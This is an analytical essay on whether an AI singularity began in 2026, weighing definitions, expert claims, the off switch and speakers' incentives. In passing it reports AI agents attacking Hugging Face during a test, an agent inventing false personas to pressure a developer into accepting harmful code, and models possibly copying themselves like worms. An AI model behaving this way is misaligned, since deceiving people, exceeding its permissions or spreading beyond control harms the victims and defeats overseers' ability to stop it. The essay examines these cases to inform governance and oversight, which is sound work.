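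4. Most of these results come from the same underlying technology, and often from a single model. Clark therefore expects the progress in programming to spread to other fields.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Clark expected the process to sustain itself. In his account, better AI helps researchers make discoveries, those discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and better infrastructure makes more capable AI possible.

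Clark's examples are evidence of what AI can do, but they do not measure how fast science is advancing. To show that science as a whole has sped up, someone would have to compare the number and importance of discoveries in 2026 with those of earlier years, in fields where AI was not already known to have succeeded. Clark mostly avoided claiming that this acceleration had happened. He called the scientific results "first signs" and put the general acceleration in "the coming years". His evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that a cause of acceleration now exists than for the claim that the acceleration is under way.

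It is also uncertain whether AI's progress in programming and mathematics will extend to the rest of science, because researchers in most fields cannot test an idea as quickly as a computer checks a proof. A drug trial takes years however quickly someone designs the drug, and robots that run experiments around the clock would remove only some of the delay. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) raises a similar doubt about METR's assessment of Anthropic, because much of the evidence in that assessment comes from tasks with clear answers.

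Clark's first step could count against his conclusion. Suppose each doubling of knowledge takes four times as much research as the one before. A thousandfold increase in research effort would then produce about five extra doublings, or 32 times as much knowledge. That gain would be enormous, but progress would slow again unless the effort kept growing. AI could keep it growing, because companies can copy a model much faster than universities can train a scientist. It remains unsettled whether copies and improvements will arrive fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty, which is the same question as whether AI research will compound.

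Clark told the audience that he was one human being who had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience for his speech, and later asked what it would mean to run "hundreds or thousands of copies of me". He expects each scientist to supervise that many artificial experts. A scientist who works 2,000 hours a year and supervises a thousand of them has two hours a year for each. She could set their goals and check samples of their output, but she could not follow their work, so every laboratory would have the review queue that software already has.

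He also quoted Vinge's sentence about having to discard old models, which Vinge tied to greater-than-human intelligence. Clark's examples fall short of that, since people chose the problems and in many cases worked on them alongside the AI. He also kept using models himself, presenting a scenario by Anthropic's economists in which US output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 43% more than today, or growth of a little over 9% a year, and the economists regard it as extreme. In a speech before the meetings, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if countries handle it well, according to Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026). Half a point a year would make the world economy about 2% larger after four years than it would otherwise be.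 The two figures cover different economies, and neither is a central forecast. But economists who took Vinge's sentence literally would have had no reason to offer either figure.

The day before the lecture, Clark told another panel that people could get AI under control if they took the task seriously, and that companies should develop "braking" technologies and share them. In the lecture he said that a "small number of years" remained to act. So Clark thinks that a singularity of speed has begun and that governments can still respond to it. Altman, in his "gentle" version, holds the same two beliefs and is more confident in the second. Neither claims that the governance definition already applies.

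### The opponents

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Altman and Musk that summer. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives had defined the term, so he supplies several definitions himself and rejects each:

- Technology has not grown beyond human control, because "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to."
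- People have not merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects.
- People can still see into the future to some extent.
- No machine can do everything that the best people can, as Good's definition requires. Of ten tasks that Marcus had set in a bet eighteen months earlier, he thought current AI could do at most two.

He also points to companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. This is good evidence that no machine can yet do every job. It matters little for the other definitions, since AI could speed up research or escape control without replacing any office workers. His count of two tasks predates the autumn's mathematical results, but those would change his answer only if every task on the list were mathematical.

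Marcus preferred Hassabis's term "foothills". He thought superintelligence unlikely this decade but did not rule it out later, and he doubted that later generations would call any one moment the singularity.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) that the term has a precise meaning: a machine repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence. They argue that current models do not improve themselves in this way, because the numbers that determine a model's behaviour stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face "learned nothing from what it did". To make it smarter, people must start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of specialist chips. Riemer and Peter accept that models help by generating training data and writing code, but they regard this as part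 of a loop that people begin and direct.

Nick Bostrom partly agrees. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says AI cannot yet learn continually, so working with it is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

However, self-improvement does not require a machine to learn while people use it. In Good's loop, each machine could stay the same throughout its life as long as it designed a better successor, so fixed models are compatible with an intelligence explosion. Riemer and Peter's better argument is that people still direct the loop. METR's findings support it, since the gains at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting researchers. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most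 important contributions to training on its own.

On the second part of their definition, Riemer and Peter argue that there "is no single ladder" for ranking people and machines. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do, so they consider it meaningless to ask which is more intelligent. If they are right, nobody could establish that machines had surpassed people, and this part of the definition could never be met. That would be a reason to drop the definition, but it would not be evidence about whether the singularity had begun by 2026.

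They conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was "a gross failure of security governance" by OpenAI, not a sign of an emerging superintelligence. That conclusion counts against Altman under their definition, but slightly in his favour under the governance definition. The governance definition is about failure to govern, though one company's failure falls far short of a general loss of control.

Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a technology advisory firm, told *Fortune* that a singularity would involve losing control of an AI that also set its own goals and could sustain itself. At Hugging Face, the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. But an AI model can do things nobody wants while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. Axios reports on an unusually permissive test, described by the UK's AI Security Institute in August,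 in which an agent from Anthropic invented false personas and used them to press a real software developer to accept harmful code. Regulators have to prevent that kind of harm whether or not the agent has its own goals.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week. He did not say which definition of the singularity fails. The same article quotes a more useful remark by the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who accepts that a gentler singularity may be under way but sees "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control".

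### Quarrels about facts and about the word

The table sets out what each definition requires and the best evidence on both sides as of December 2026.

| Definition | What it requires | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | What people disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster science (Clark) | AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up | Important mathematical results that nobody has read in full | The clearest gains are in code and mathematics, and experiments elsewhere remain slow | Facts |
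| Self-improvement (Good) | AI builds better AI in a loop that runs away | METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic | People direct the research, and one rise in pace does not establish a runaway loop | Facts, and how much people may still do |
| Superhuman intelligence (Musk) | Machines outdo people at all mental tasks | The Riemann proof | AI cannot drive in all conditions or match a child at many physical tasks | Mostly the word |
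| Limit on foresight (Vinge) | Forecasts past a certain point are useless | Forecasts for full automation or its near equivalents differ by decades | Some trends in test scores held for about a year | Facts, and how short a horizon has to be |
| Merger (Kurzweil) | People extend their brains with AI | A few patients control computers through implants | Nobody's thinking takes place partly in the cloud | Nothing, since neither side claims it has happened |
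| Governance definition | Change outpaces people's ability to model and govern many connected systems | OpenAI's late discovery of its agents' attack, and the EU's patchy knowledge of such incidents | Developers have stopped training and withheld a model, and most systems change slowly | Facts that nobody has measured, and how many systems must be involved |

The exchange between Musk and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is largely about the word "superintelligence". LeCun replied that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" that could not drive a car in all conditions, when most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports that one user answered that a 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to those 20 hours, and another that driverless cars already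 carry paying passengers. Musk and LeCun could agree on what every existing system can do and still disagree about whether to call any of them superintelligent.

Others agree on what the singularity is but disagree about whether current events meet the definition. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who disagree in this way. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, finds the same kind of disagreement among well-informed people. He thinks the best sceptics accept that AI is heading towards automated research, superhuman ability and a transformed world, and dispute only how fast and how far. He sympathises with them but finds none of their arguments decisive, so he thinks they have to allow that the other side may be right. On 23 November, *The five most important debates in AI right now*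 (Lee and Thompson, 2026) still listed recursive self-improvement as a possibility for 2027.

The dispute over whether Anthropic has met its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is a factual one, because the company's policy defines the threshold. Capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's report. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is close enough to 2 for both views to be reasonable. Anthropic and Cotra could still disagree about which earlier period to compare it with, but unlike Altman and Marcus, they know what evidence would settle the matter.

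Definitions will also matter in law. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement if governments regulate it. A rule limited to models that change themselves without human help would exempt everything Anthropic did in 2026, while Altman's "larval" standard would cover any laboratory whose staff write code with AI.

### "We could switch it off"

Marcus and Jackson both rely on the off switch. Mowshowitz, who is much more worried than either, agrees that there is one: "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop." Nobody who says the singularity has begun seems to deny this. The off switch is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI has already escaped all human power. But to govern a system, people have to act in time, and for that the switch must pass four tests.

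1. **Someone has to notice the problem.** In July, OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to find that its agents were probably responsible. Marcus calls the episode "a drill", because a person launched the test, OpenAI had not put its ordinary safeguards in place, and a physical firewall would have prevented the attack. If it was a drill, the result was poor, since the victim raised the alarm. The problem is also larger than one attack. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of questionable behaviour by their models, according to an Axios report cited in the newsletter Telling the Future.

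2. **Someone with the power to stop has to decide to do so.** Single companies managed this in 2026, within days of learning of a problem. An industry-wide stop is harder. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

3. **The switch has to reach every copy.** Amodei's warning about a botnet applies here, and so does the simpler case of models that other people have downloaded. The Standard's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI* mentions a report by Anthropic suggesting that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between computers as worms do.

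4. **People have to be able to bear the cost.** This gets harder as hospitals, banks and software companies build AI into their work. They could survive a five-second pause, as the futures market did in 2010, but perhaps not a month without a system that had replaced their old procedures.

The second test causes the most trouble for Marcus, because he adds that greed is the main reason nobody uses the switch. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Clark, in a lecture at Oxford in May, said slowing AI down to give people more time would be better but would not happen, because companies and countries compete. In October he compared the industry to Formula One at night, perhaps without brakes. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters of Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Huang and President Trump among its opponents. By mid-October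 no coordinated slowdown had followed. If the leaders of these companies are sincere, they have a switch and want everyone to use it, but cannot make that happen.

People have not necessarily lost control of AI just because they haven't slowed it down, though. Governments could ban cars but choose not to, because most voters want to drive, and they still govern traffic. Some opponents of an AI slowdown, including the elected president of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, have likewise decided that the benefits justify the risks. If his decision is reckless, he is governing AI badly, which is not evidence that nobody can govern it.

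Greed and rivalry are also different problems from speed. Countries have known for decades how to burn less coal and have often failed to agree to do it, but no one calls that a singularity. The governance definition requires change to outpace people's ability to respond. If companies would refuse to stop no matter how much time they had, their refusal is a familiar kind of failure. It becomes relevant to the definition when governments would eventually force them to stop, through a law or a treaty, but the technology would become dangerous first.

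The off switch therefore shows that the loss of control is neither complete nor irreversible, but it doesn't settle whether people govern AI. To help answer that question, developers could practise shutting down a widely used model and record how many customers had no working alternative, who had to approve the decision, and how long it took to find every copy. A regulator could then compare that time with how fast a fault might spread. Neither side's evidence includes such a test across several companies.

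### Could Allenby's signs have come out negative?

A sign is informative only if it would probably have been absent had the singularity not begun. Allenby gave no threshold for any of his six, such as how fast technology has to change or how many institutions have to fail, and other periods would score highly too. An observer in 1932 could have checked them all:

- Electricity, cars, aircraft and radio had spread within a few decades.
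- Banks were failing across Europe and the United States.
- Frightened voters in Germany were turning to extremist parties.
- The Bank of England, among the most respected institutions in the world, had been unable to defend the pound.
- Britain had tried in 1925 to restore the pre-war economy by returning to gold at the old exchange rate.
- The League of Nations could not stop Japan's conquest of Manchuria.

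This is the objection that every age qualifies, applied to a checklist. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a singularity has begun, and that each sign would appear 95% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it had not. Finding all six signs would raise her estimate only to about 13%. If each sign would appear just 50% of the time without a singularity, finding all six would raise it to about 84%. Both figures assume that the signs are independent. They are not, because failing institutions account for three of Allenby's six, so a single cause could produce several signs at once.

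Measurement could show that some of the signs are absent. In 1958, about three-quarters of Americans told pollsters that they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, so by that measure one American institution was not breaking down. The share was only about a quarter when Allenby wrote, and he could have cited that figure as evidence for the sign. But it had already fallen to about a quarter by 1980, before the Web existed. Even measured this way, the sign would have appeared decades too early, because of Vietnam, Watergate and inflation.

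Readers can also judge the sign about fantasy to be absent for the wrong reason. Allenby's examples are European attempts to protect a privacy that he thinks no longer exists, American use of antitrust law against Google and Facebook, and China's efforts to bring its technology companies under central direction. Readers who think these policies can work would judge the sign absent, but their disagreement with Allenby would be about policy, and no change in the pace of technology would resolve it.

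Every item on Allenby's list had already been met in 2021, so nothing AI has done since could change the result. Either the early stages of a singularity began before ChatGPT, which he might accept, or the list cannot be used to detect one. His defence is that he was sketching a scenario in a blog post to help people think about institutions. The list is good enough for that purpose, but it is not evidence that the scenario has come true.

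With some later signs, it was easier to tell when they had not appeared. According to Bauschard, Yudkowsky noted that people had for decades named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. That sign did not appear until November 2026, and anyone can now see that it has. Bauschard cites it as evidence that the singularity is already beginning, along with rival proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation and six papers that Google's agents produced in one day. He marks which results outsiders have not checked, and says his case depends on the pattern of AI producing new knowledge, some of which people use to build better AI.

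His best example of knowledge that feeds back into AI is the faster method for multiplying tables of numbers, the basic operation in AI models. But earlier record-setting methods saved time only on tables far too large for any real computer, and a theorem about how fast multiplication can be does not by itself make a chip faster. METR's evidence from inside Anthropic supports the existence of this feedback loop much more directly. The Riemann proof is a sign of what machines can do, but neither a positive nor a negative result would be strong evidence about whether people can govern them.

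Szczerba's advice to business owners suggests a better kind of sign for the governance definition. He wants them to know what "evidence would show autonomy increasing faster than their controls". A company could count how many actions its agents take without approval and what share of the harmful ones its staff catch before they do damage. Only a continuing fall in that share would count as a sign, so a year in which the number of actions doubled but staff caught the same share would not.

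### What the speakers have to gain

Nearly everyone who says the singularity has begun sells AI. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when Clark spoke, and its revenue had risen 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, according to Infobae. Investors will pay more for a company that is about to transform science than for one that sells programming tools. Altman and Musk also gain if the public believes their industry has reached a turning point. Some people even called the attack on Hugging Face a marketing stunt.

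The sceptics have interests too. Huang's company sells more chips if nobody slows AI down, and talk of a singularity encourages people to demand a slowdown. Info-Tech sells advice to companies that want to adopt AI without alarming their boards. Riemer and Peter's article, which ends by recommending education, appears on a university page that also offers to develop custom courses. These interests don't make their account of how models work less accurate.

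Clark's interests are a poor guide to which of his claims are false, because they can explain almost anything he says. If he promises growth, he may be raising the value of his shares. If he asks for regulation, he may be trying to burden smaller rivals, as the White House and other supporters of faster AI have alleged.

They do matter when a speaker offers only his word. Altman's podcast remark and Musk's post contain no evidence, so the public has only the two men's judgement to go on and good reason to discount it. The Riemann proof doesn't need to be discounted in this way, because independent programs have checked it. METR's assessment falls in between, since outside researchers reached the conclusions but Anthropic chose what the public could read.

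The listing documents are harder to interpret. A company can face lawsuits if its listing documents mislead investors, so "may imminently meet" deserves more weight than a boast in an interview. But lawyers include even unlikely risks in such documents to protect the company later, which gives Anthropic a reason to mention the threshold early. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy, which would give outsiders a more direct statement to compare with METR's.
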